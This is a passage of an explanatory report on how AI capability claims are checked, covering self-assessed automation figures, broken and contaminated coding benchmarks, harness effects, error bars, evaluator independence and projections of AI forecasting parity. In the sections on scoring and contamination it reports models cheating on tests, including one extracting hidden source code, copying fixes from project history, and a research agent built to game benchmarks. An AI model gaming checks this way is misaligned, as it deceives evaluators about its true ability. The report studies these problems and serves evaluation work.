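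凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic got its figure of 26% for the share of its internal AI research and development led by Claude. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents from July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation level.

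Using a separate grader doesn't make the rating independent, because the grader and the model it grades are both versions of Claude. Models often rate their own work too generously, and Trabelsi and colleagues found that they also overrate AI in general. Neither finding can be used to correct this index, since nobody has measured how generous Claude is on this scale. Even a small bias could matter, because so much of the work is at AL3, just below AL4. Suppose 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the grader wrongly promotes one in ten AL3 tasks. The true share at AL4 would then be about 19% rather than 26%, since 19 + 0.1 × 71 is roughly 26.

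The rise from under 1% in February to 26% is more reliable than the 26% figure itself, provided that Anthropic rated both months in the same way. Equally generous grading in both months couldn't have produced the rise by itself. But the index counts tasks that pass a threshold, so a modest improvement across many tasks near that threshold can raise the index sharply.

Using people instead of Claude wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's earlier claims about automated research and cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from similar surveys. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. The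 company plans to let outside evaluators work inside it and monitor such figures.

The 26% figure is also not the share of researchers that Claude could replace. Five days after publishing the index, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Opus 5.5 that the model was "far from substituting for" its scientists and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures did not show that AI had doubled the pace of development for any sustained period, and the company reported that external testing was consistent with this assessment. An AI can do most of the steps in a quarter of the work without doubling the speed of the whole project, because people still have to supervise that work and do much of the rest.

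### A test that its maker didn't win

Companies sometimes publish tests that their own models do not win, as Google DeepMind did in November 2026 with *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). *Humanity's First Exam* gave 18 models 544 prompts that most people would find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related tasks. The main score is the share of families on which a model is consistently right across repeated attempts and variants.

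*An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the best score, 92.4%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol and then Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

The way Google chose the questions may have contributed to this order. Kelly and colleagues kept an initial question only if at least one of five existing models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of the five were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Selecting questions that a model fails lowers that model's score, and probably the scores of successors that share its weaknesses. Google may therefore have lowered its own models' scores more than OpenAI's, though the models in the final ranking were newer and the effect could be small.

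The exam is good evidence that a company will sometimes publish a result that favours a rival. It can't show how often companies withhold such results, because outsiders don't see unpublished tests. Google also released only about a fifth of the prompts. It could train on the rest, which its rivals can't see, so a future Gemini win on this exam would need more outside checking than OpenAI's did.

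## What makes an independent benchmark trustworthy, and where it fails

To settle the programmer's question, an outside evaluator would choose a set of coding tasks, keep them secret from both developers, run both systems under the same conditions, check the results, and estimate how much of the difference could be luck. Each step removes an error that affects self-assessments but can introduce another, and some of these new errors are larger than the gaps between the leading models.

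### Choosing the tasks

A fixed list of tasks makes clear what it means to claim that one model programs better than another. If an outsider chooses the tasks, neither company can pick the ones that suit its own model. The comparison then depends on whether the tasks are fair.

The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from real faults in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the code and a description of the fault, and its fix has to pass automatic checks that it can't see. OpenAI picked the 500 tasks in 2024 after having three engineers review each of 1,699 candidates. Many unfair tasks still got through, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious problems in 59.4%. In 35.5%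 of the 138 tasks, the checks required a detail that the description didn't mention. One check looked for a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the checks covered features that the description left out.

Those 59.4% amount to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that fixed every fault as described, but never guessed a hidden requirement, would score about 84%. The best score had already reached 80.9%, so the remaining differences between top models could easily reflect how well each one guessed hidden requirements. Because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, the audit doesn't show how many tasks accept a wrong fix.

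OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's later audit of that benchmark. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and a separate panel of five engineers per task judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

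For 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers' main complaint was that the checks would pass an incomplete fix. The other broken tasks, about 25% of the benchmark, had checks that could reject a correct fix, so a model that never guessed should score no more than about 75%. Since the best model scored 80.3%, either the engineers were too strict or the model passed some of that 25% through luck, good guesses or knowledge of the solution.

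A broken task doesn't affect how two systems rank against each other if both fail it. To find out whether the broken tasks changed any model's rank, outsiders would have to rescore the models without them. They can't, because OpenAI published its findings but not its verdict on each task (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*).

### Keeping the answers out of training

A high score can reflect memory rather than skill, and neither the model nor its developer can always distinguish the two. Using questions that no developer has seen removes this problem. The SWE-bench tasks were public from the start. To test whether models had memorised them, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description. Gemini needed only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2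 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and while working on one of them it recalled, from the project's release notes, a requirement that the task hadn't stated.

Models can also find answers during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change history. An evaluator can prevent this by deleting later changes from that history and cutting off network access, as Epoch AI does on SWE-bench Verified.

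Outsiders can't check a benchmark's tasks if they are kept secret, as with CAISI's PortBench, so faults like those OpenAI found might go unnoticed for years. The evaluator also has to send the secret questions to the model, which often runs on its developer's computers. Epoch AI notes that other hosting companies often give better guarantees of data security than the developer does, but they are a major source of errors in running the model.

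### The same conditions for every model

A self-assessment rarely specifies tools or a computing budget, but an outside evaluator can give every model the same budget and the same *harness*, the software that supplies its prompts and tools during a test. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes one such set-up. Models normally get a similar prompt, a few tools for running commands and editing files, and a limit of 2 million tokens (the word fragments they read and write). Stored text that they reread does not count towards the limit.

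Changing the harness on this benchmark moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI. When CAISI ran the same benchmark, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 7 points apart, so a harness that suited the lower-scoring model could reverse their order. Other choices matter much less. For example, Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, and leaving them out of the public leaderboard would lower GPT-5 Mini's score there from 59.9% to 59.8%.

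A benchmark measures what a model does rather than what it predicts it will do, but a technical failure can look like a wrong answer. Epoch AI ran the same downloadable models through different hosting companies and got different scores. Some hosts refused requests when they were busy, and some cut answers short. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so three effort levels gave the same result. Epoch AI deliberately counted such errors as failures in this experiment, which it normally avoids doing in its published scores. The hosts had more trouble with a newer model than with established ones, which matters because people most want new models compared.

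The clearest example of a harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to work out by playing. The model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two headline scores from September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The table shows Astra's results on the same private games with each harness, at different reasoning levels.

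| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models to keep the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condense the history when it gets long. Astra's 62.7% with the Standard harness is therefore the score to compare with other models' Standard scores. Its 99.9% with the adapter is a better guide to what it can do in a product that has those features. The adapter run cost about $19,000, and the Standard run about $26,000. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter than at maximum effort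 without it.

OpenAI used the 99.9% figure to announce Astra. News outlets then compared it with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage made this mistake. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points rather than 92, which is still a very large improvement but much smaller than the one reported.

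The Standard harness is the same for everyone, but it isn't neutral. Two OpenAI researchers argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published before Astra's release, that the harness held GPT-5.6 Sol back. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and eventually its record of the earliest moves, so Sol had to keep working out the game again. OpenAI trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, and its products let them do so. With both settings changed, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

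OpenAI benefits from this argument, but ARC Prize later ran Astra both ways itself and confirmed that such features can make a large difference. It still defends the Standard harness because it thinks a system with truly general intelligence should manage without special support. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score, clearly labelled. The adapter scores would be more useful to the programmer, provided that the competitor was also tested with its own maker's features.

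### Scoring work that may be dishonest

An agent's own report that it has finished a job is unreliable, as the robot experiment showed. An automatic check replaces that report, but an agent can sometimes pass the check without doing the work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to do this. It got perfect or nearly perfect scores on several well-known benchmarks without solving a single task.

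Ordinary models do this too. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for instance, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the attempts that involved cheating.

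| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often a model does the job as instructed. This may understate ability, though, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model for work it never did. Excluding cheating attempts avoids both problems, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. Only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports.

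METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement, so it relied partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, Sol's developer. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks.

Some work, such as an essay or a web page, has no automatic check, so evaluators often use judge models, which brings back the biases described earlier. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of web agents, where human experts ranked Claude 3.7 Sonnet first but a GPT-4o mini judge ranked GPT-4o first.

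### How much of a lead could be luck

A chatbot that says it is 5 points better than its competitor gives no margin of error. An evaluator can calculate one. Suppose the chatbot solves 70 of 100 tasks and the competitor solves 75. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all the tasks the evaluator could have chosen. A different sample would give somewhat different scores, and the *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. If the two systems had solved separate random samples, the standard error of the difference would be

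√(0.70 × 0.30 / 100 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.063,

or about 6 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so the competitor's true lead could be anything from −7 to +17 points. Two equally good systems would differ by 5 points or more over 40% of the time.

If both systems attempt the same 100 tasks, the evaluator can compare them task by task. Say both solve 63, both fail 18, the competitor alone solves 12 and the chatbot alone solves 7. The totals are still 75 and 70, but the 81 tasks with the same outcome add nothing to the difference. A sample with unusually hard tasks would lower both scores, and most of that bad luck cancels out. The standard error is now

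√((0.12 + 0.07 − 0.05²) / 100) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 points. The interval runs from −3.5 to +13.5, so even the paired comparison can't establish which system is better. With the same pattern of results, the evaluator would need about 290 tasks to rule out a tie, compared with about 610 for separate samples.

A programmer can use the same idea on a handful of real bugs. Suppose the two chatbots get different results on six bugs, and the same one fixes all six. If the chatbots were equally good, a result that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time.

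Repeating each task also helps, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated how far apart two models' scores must be to differ significantly on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of the problems, the gap must be at least 11 points if the evaluator treats the scores as independent. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging each model's results over many attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4. Repetition can't remove the chance variation that comes from which problems are in the benchmark.

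Related questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. DROP, a reading test, has many questions about each passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get several of them wrong. Miller found that the correct standard error for one Anthropic model was about three times the figure calculated by treating the questions as unrelated.

The top score on a leaderboard is probably due partly to luck. The same effect raised the best of Meta's 27 private scores, but it occurs even if no company hides anything. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated its size on SWE-bench Verified, where two of 173 systems tied for first place with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 of the 500 tasks at random, ranked all the systems on each draw, and recorded how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full set. After adjusting for the smaller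 samples, they estimated that the leaders' scores were 0.9 points too high. The record on this benchmark rose 13 times in 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues place 13 systems in a leading group whose order the benchmark can't reliably determine.

Huang reached a similar conclusion by comparing the top ten systems in pairs. In 39 of the 45 pairs, the difference was either within the margin of error or less than 2 points. After a correction for making so many comparisons, none of the 45 differences was clear. A much larger test doesn't always separate leading models, because their scores can be very close. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions were too few to separate four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the benchmark's top ten.

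These margins of error account only for chance. They don't widen when a sixth of the tasks are broken or the harness suits one model better, so a narrow margin can make a bad comparison look precise.

### Who pays and who grants access

Outside evaluators have no model to sell, but they still need funding. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for leading AI companies to pay into a common fund for assessments, because charitable funding is unpredictable and insufficient. A common fund would stop any one company from paying for its own assessment, but evaluators would still depend on the industry as a whole. Smaller contributions can matter too. OpenRouter, which connects users to many hosting companies, paid for the credits Epoch AI used on its service in hosting experiments. Epoch AI disclosed this and says it kept full editorial control.

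Access is harder to make independent. Anyone can test a public model, but only the developer can provide an unreleased version, the model's unedited reasoning or a version without its safety restrictions. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) warns that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. Evaluators who expect to need access again therefore have a reason to be lenient.

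METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much control a developer can keep over an outside test. OpenAI supplied special versions of the model under a confidentiality agreement, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not lead METR to change any conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

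In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's, which should make it easier to see how a model behaves before release. However, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that disputes over publishing findings already threaten the evaluators' independence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends agreeing on access rights beforehand, so that a developer can't restrict access when an evaluator finds something worrying. It also suggests that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, as financial auditors must.

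Government evaluators don't need a company's money, but they have national interests, which is one reason to be careful with CAISI's tests of Chinese models. International cooperation could help. NAAIMES (2026), a network that develops shared methods for evaluating AI, lists nine countries and the European Union as members. They include the United States but not China, so the network can check whether an American result depends on one agency's choices, but it can't offer a Chinese company a neutral evaluator.

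### Combining developer and outside tests

Developers have some advantages over outside testers. They know which settings their models need, as OpenAI showed on ARC-AGI-3, and an outsider who ignores this knowledge may publish a score that is far too low. Developers can also test a model months before anyone else sees it. OpenAI paid for the engineers who exposed faults in two popular coding benchmarks.

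People argue for outside testing because a developer can choose the test, the settings and which results to publish. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, describing the usual practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". Even the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), accepts that outside assessments can confirm a company's safety claims and add methodological independence.

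Developers and outside testers can divide the work. Each developer would provide early access and written instructions for getting the best from its model, as OpenAI did when it gave METR a guide to its coding harness. The tester would choose the tasks, keep them secret and commit to them before seeing any results. It would first reproduce a published score to check its set-up, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's model on GPQA-Diamond. Then it would run every model twice, once with a common harness and once with the settings its developer recommends. If the same system wins both times by more than the margin of error, no developer can reasonably blame the harness. If the winner changes, the programmer should go by the set-up closer to the product on offer.

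The outside evaluator also needs a contractual right to publish its findings, and should publish enough for others to check them. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, recommends disclosing enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, for other evaluators to repeat it. Ganhotra would attach an audit record to every score, including what reviewers found wrong with the tasks and a second score on the tasks known to be sound. An evaluator that keeps its tasks secret can still number them and publish which ones each system solved, so that anyone can make the paired comparison without seeing the questions.

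## Predicting parity from trends

If the programmer asks when the chatbot will overtake its competitor, the chatbot may answer that it is improving fast and should soon catch up, without accounting for how fast the competitor is improving.

### Gap, lag and time to parity

The simplest case is a target that stays where it is, such as a fixed score. If a system is *G* points below the target and gains *r* points a year, then

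time to parity = *G* / *r*.

A rival that is also improving moves the target. The follower then closes the gap only by the difference between its own rate, *r*F, and the leader's rate, *r*L:

time to parity = *G* / (*r*F − *r*L).

The table shows a follower that is 10 points behind a leader gaining 14 points a year.

| Follower's gain per year | Lag today | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 16 points | 8.6 months | 5 years |
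| 15 points | 8.6 months | 10 years |
| 14 points | 8.6 months | Never |

The lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. It equals *G* / *r*L, here 10/14 of a year, and doesn't depend on the follower's rate. A follower that is 8 months behind won't necessarily draw level in 8 months. It would if, for example, the leader stopped improving and the follower kept up the leader's old pace. CAISI's estimate that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about 8 months behind is a lag, so it doesn't predict when V4 Pro will reach parity.

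Dividing one formula by the other gives

time to parity = lag × *r*L / (*r*F − *r*L).

A follower that gains 16 points a year takes seven times its lag to catch up, and one that gains 15 takes fourteen times its lag. Most benchmarks can't reliably measure the one-point difference in yearly gains that doubles this time.

A shrinking lag is better evidence that a follower is catching up. After one year, the follower that gains 16 points has cut the gap to 8 points and the lag to 6.9 months, while the follower that gains 14 points is still 8.6 months behind.

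Epoch AI first estimated that open models, which anyone can download, lag the best models by about 3 months, and later put the lag at about 4. A change of one month could easily be noise, but the two estimates don't show open models closing the gap. If the lag stays at 4 months, open models will match today's best model in 4 months, but the best model will have improved by then.

### How the starting date changes a trend

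A rate of improvement estimated from past results depends on how far back you look. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, doubles every 207 days if the trend starts in 2019 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024.

Going from a model that can handle 5-hour tasks to one that can handle 40-hour tasks takes three doublings, which is about 20 months at the slower rate and 9 months at the faster one. The choice of rate also affects estimates of lag. A model with a quarter of the leader's time horizon is two doublings behind, which could mean nearly 14 months or about 6.

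Neither window is obviously right. Starting in 2019 includes more models but assumes that progress from years ago still helps predict today's pace. The trend since 2024 follows the recent pace more closely but may reflect a temporary spurt rather than a lasting change. A comparison should at least use the same window for both systems. If a chatbot used the trend since 2024 for its own maker and the trend since 2019 for a competitor, its maker would appear to be improving 2.3 times as fast, even if their histories were identical.

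### A projection that could be checked

The Forecasting Research Institute has published predictions of when AI systems will match *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, asks for probabilities on 500 new yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are "dataset" questions generated from records such as share prices and inflation figures. The other half are "market" questions from prediction platforms, for example whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due, so models can't have memorised them.

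The institute collected the superforecasters' predictions once, in July 2024, so their accuracy is a fixed target and the simpler formula applies. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the gap of 0.020 amounted to 15 months of progress. Extending the trend in a straight line gave parity in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

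They presented this as evidence in a disagreement between the statistician Nate Silver, who expected parity in 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected it in one or two. They also warned that the last part of the gap might be the hardest to close.

Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds updated the projection in January 2026 in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, after outside teams had begun to enter their own systems. The gap had narrowed to 0.017, and the projected date was still November 2026. The table compares both projections with the institute's later reports.

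| Questions | October projection | January projection | Later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 | June 2026 | AI systems matched superforecasters in May |
| Market | March 2026 | August 2026 | One AI system ranked higher by July |
| All | November 2026 | November 2026 | Parity "likely" in July |

Both projections put parity on all questions later than parity on either half, which seems odd. One likely reason is that no single model led on both halves. In October, OpenAI's o3 was the best model on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 was the best on market questions.

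The narrowing of the gap between October and January is less informative than it looks, because scores published on different dates can't simply be subtracted from each other. The best systems scored 0.102 in January, no better than GPT-4.5's 0.101 in October. The January gap of 0.017 implies that the superforecasters' score had worsened from 0.081 to about 0.085, although they had made no new forecasts. GPT-4.5's score must also have worsened, since the new systems ranked above it. Scores on ForecastBench can change as more questions resolve and the institute revises its estimates of how hard the questions were.

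The scale also affects the date. In March 2026, the institute adopted the *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

On the Brier Index, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. Converting Brier scores to this index doesn't change the rankings, but a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other. GPT-4 scored 0.131 in the October analysis and came out 23 months before GPT-4.5. A straight line through the two models' Brier scores reaches the superforecasters' 0.081 about 15 months after GPT-4.5's release. If all three scores are first converted to the Brier Index, the line reaches the superforecasters' score about 17 months after that release.

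### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were "statistically indistinguishable" from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. If this is right, parity arrived roughly four months before the projected date, well within both intervals.

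However, the systems that reached parity differed from those used to measure the October trend. Bastani and colleagues had tested models with simple prompts and no access to news. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information, combines forecasts from several models and has another model review the reasoning. As with a change of harness, its results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The predicted date was roughly right, but the trend in the models alone doesn't explain why.

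"Statistically indistinguishable" is also a weaker claim than "equal". For Cassi, the institute reports a p-value of 0.41. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind entries were between 0.14 and 0.16. Parity is easier to claim when a test has few questions, because such a test often fails to detect a real difference, and only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had resolved by August.

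### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human forecasts date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. The paper's factual point is correct, and the institute lists the age of the forecasts among its caveats. The superforecasters and the newest systems have not answered any of the same questions, and the statistical adjustment used to compare them becomes less reliable over time.

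If superforecasters have improved since 2024, perhaps by using AI, the moving-target formula applies. Suppose their Brier score improved by 0.004 a year. The October gap would then take 0.020 / (0.016 − 0.004) years, or 20 months, to close instead of 15. Nobody has measured how fast superforecasters are improving, so 0.004 is only an illustration.

Good Judgment adds that the superforecasters in the exercise worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their answers. But the target is the median of 39 people's forecasts, which is usually more accurate than one person's. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* complained that comparing one model with a crowd was unfair to the model. That complaint mattered more in October than in July, since Cassi's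 system also combines several forecasts.

The choice of questions is harder to defend. Good Judgment notes that some "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, need data more than judgement. It cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten that market. The test covered one system and one narrow kind of question. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had made a similar case in April, when superforecasters still led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8 on the Brier Index.

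The institute planned to collect new superforecaster predictions in autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. It doesn't appear to have published results from that round. Good Judgment expects the main flaw to remain if superforecasters again each make only one forecast, working alone.

### Copied prices and lucky entries

Most ForecastBench entries have access to the prediction market's price, expressed as a probability, for each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Good Judgment complains that it was unclear from the July announcement whether the new leaders were doing the same.

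In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. For market questions, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 on questions where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Adding the average difficulty of all market questions, 0.0769, gives 0.0596, which is 75.6 on the Brier Index. The table shows how this score compares with other results in August.

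| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Typical model run by the institute, without the price | 51.5 |
| Typical model run by the institute, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price shown to forecasters, unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the institute's own runs did little better than always answering 50%. With the price, they improved by more than 16 points but would have done better still by copying it. Copying therefore explains much of the typical model's score. It can't explain Cassi's lead over the price, because a perfect copier would score nearly 6 points less than Cassi. Looking up a fresher price wouldn't fully explain the lead either, since copying the price on the day forecasts were due would score 72.3.

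The superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them when explaining their forecasts. The comparison with Cassi is fair in that respect, but it measures how much each added to the market's forecast, which is a narrower skill than forecasting from scratch.

A survey respondent quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* warned that with enough evaluations one system would eventually pass the human mark by chance. Dominus tested 527 entries, including the superforecasters, against the price they had seen. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 were worse than the price and none was better. Without the correction, only Cassi and the superforecasters clearly beat it. Most of the 527 were far worse than the price, but for about 90 the true difference could have been zero, and chance alone would put about two of those 90 clearly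 ahead.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters deserve the more lenient test because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument works for the superforecasters, who were the standard of comparison from the start, but less well for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it had topped the leaderboard on largely the same questions. Some of Cassi's 1-point lead over the superforecasters is therefore probably luck, as with the leader of any large table. The institute says its results fit parity better than an AI lead.

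Dominus also found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because harder questions had entered the pool. A plot of the published index would therefore show a steep decline in human performance that had not occurred. The superforecasters' lead over the due-date price also shrank, from 4.0 points to 3.3, although no one had changed a forecast. Dominus recommends comparing the adjusted scores, which stay fixed once a question has resolved.

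### Testing against people who are still forecasting

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid several of these problems. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes how ten professional forecasters and a team of ten AI bots answered the same 99 questions in early 2026. The professionals could discuss each question for three days, and the bots couldn't see their forecasts. Metaculus chose the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the 99 couldn't help a bot get onto the team.

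The head-to-head score for a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes" is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

A score of 0 means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series.

| Tournament | Bots' score against professionals |
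|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

These results show that a trend can be badly misleading. On a straight line through the first four, the bots fall further behind by 3.5 points a quarter. Extending that line in mid-2025 would have led to the prediction that the bots would never catch up, yet they were almost level by the next tournament in the series. Each of the four early scores had a margin of error of about 10 points, so the apparent decline could easily have been noise.

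Good Judgment cited these tournaments in July as evidence that professionals still led "by a large margin". That was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026. The spring margin of error ran from −4.9 to +2.4, so either side could have had a modest lead, and the summer difference was also far from significant. These results support the institute's claim of near-parity without relying on old human forecasts or visible market prices. But they cover short-term questions and only the best bots. A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.1.

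The team scores also understate how well the professionals did as individuals. In the summer, four of them ranked above every bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. One win in so large a field is weaker evidence than the team comparison.

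In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its community of forecasters by April 2026 and professional forecasters by mid-2027. The projection appears to be based on models given a standard prompt, so the tournaments, where developers add search and other tools, can't confirm it.

Some earlier claims of parity came from tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes one with 177 questions, in which a language model system had a Brier score of 0.0934 and a human crowd 0.0952 (lower is better). Before the researchers rescaled the system's probabilities, it scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, and they did not rescale the crowd's forecasts. The system's news search may also have returned articles written after the events.

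### Can language models forecast AI progress?

AI progress has been unusually hard for both people and machines to predict, so a chatbot that forecasts elections well may still be a poor source for predictions about its own future. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published in November 2026, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated that progress every year. One of the failures it lists is from that summer, when they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics during 2026.

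One such miss proves little, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Several misses in a row may also share one cause, since advances in different AI skills tend to happen at the same time. The essay's other explanation is that good forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust only slightly, which works poorly when progress is accelerating. Telling an AI forecaster to assume fast progress doesn't seem to help. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said the AI then raises its estimates on every AI question without working out the consequences.

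The institute also surveyed people about when AI would beat the human score on ForecastBench. In results published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. The July announcement was of parity rather than a clear win, so it doesn't refute these dates, but it makes the later ones seem too late.

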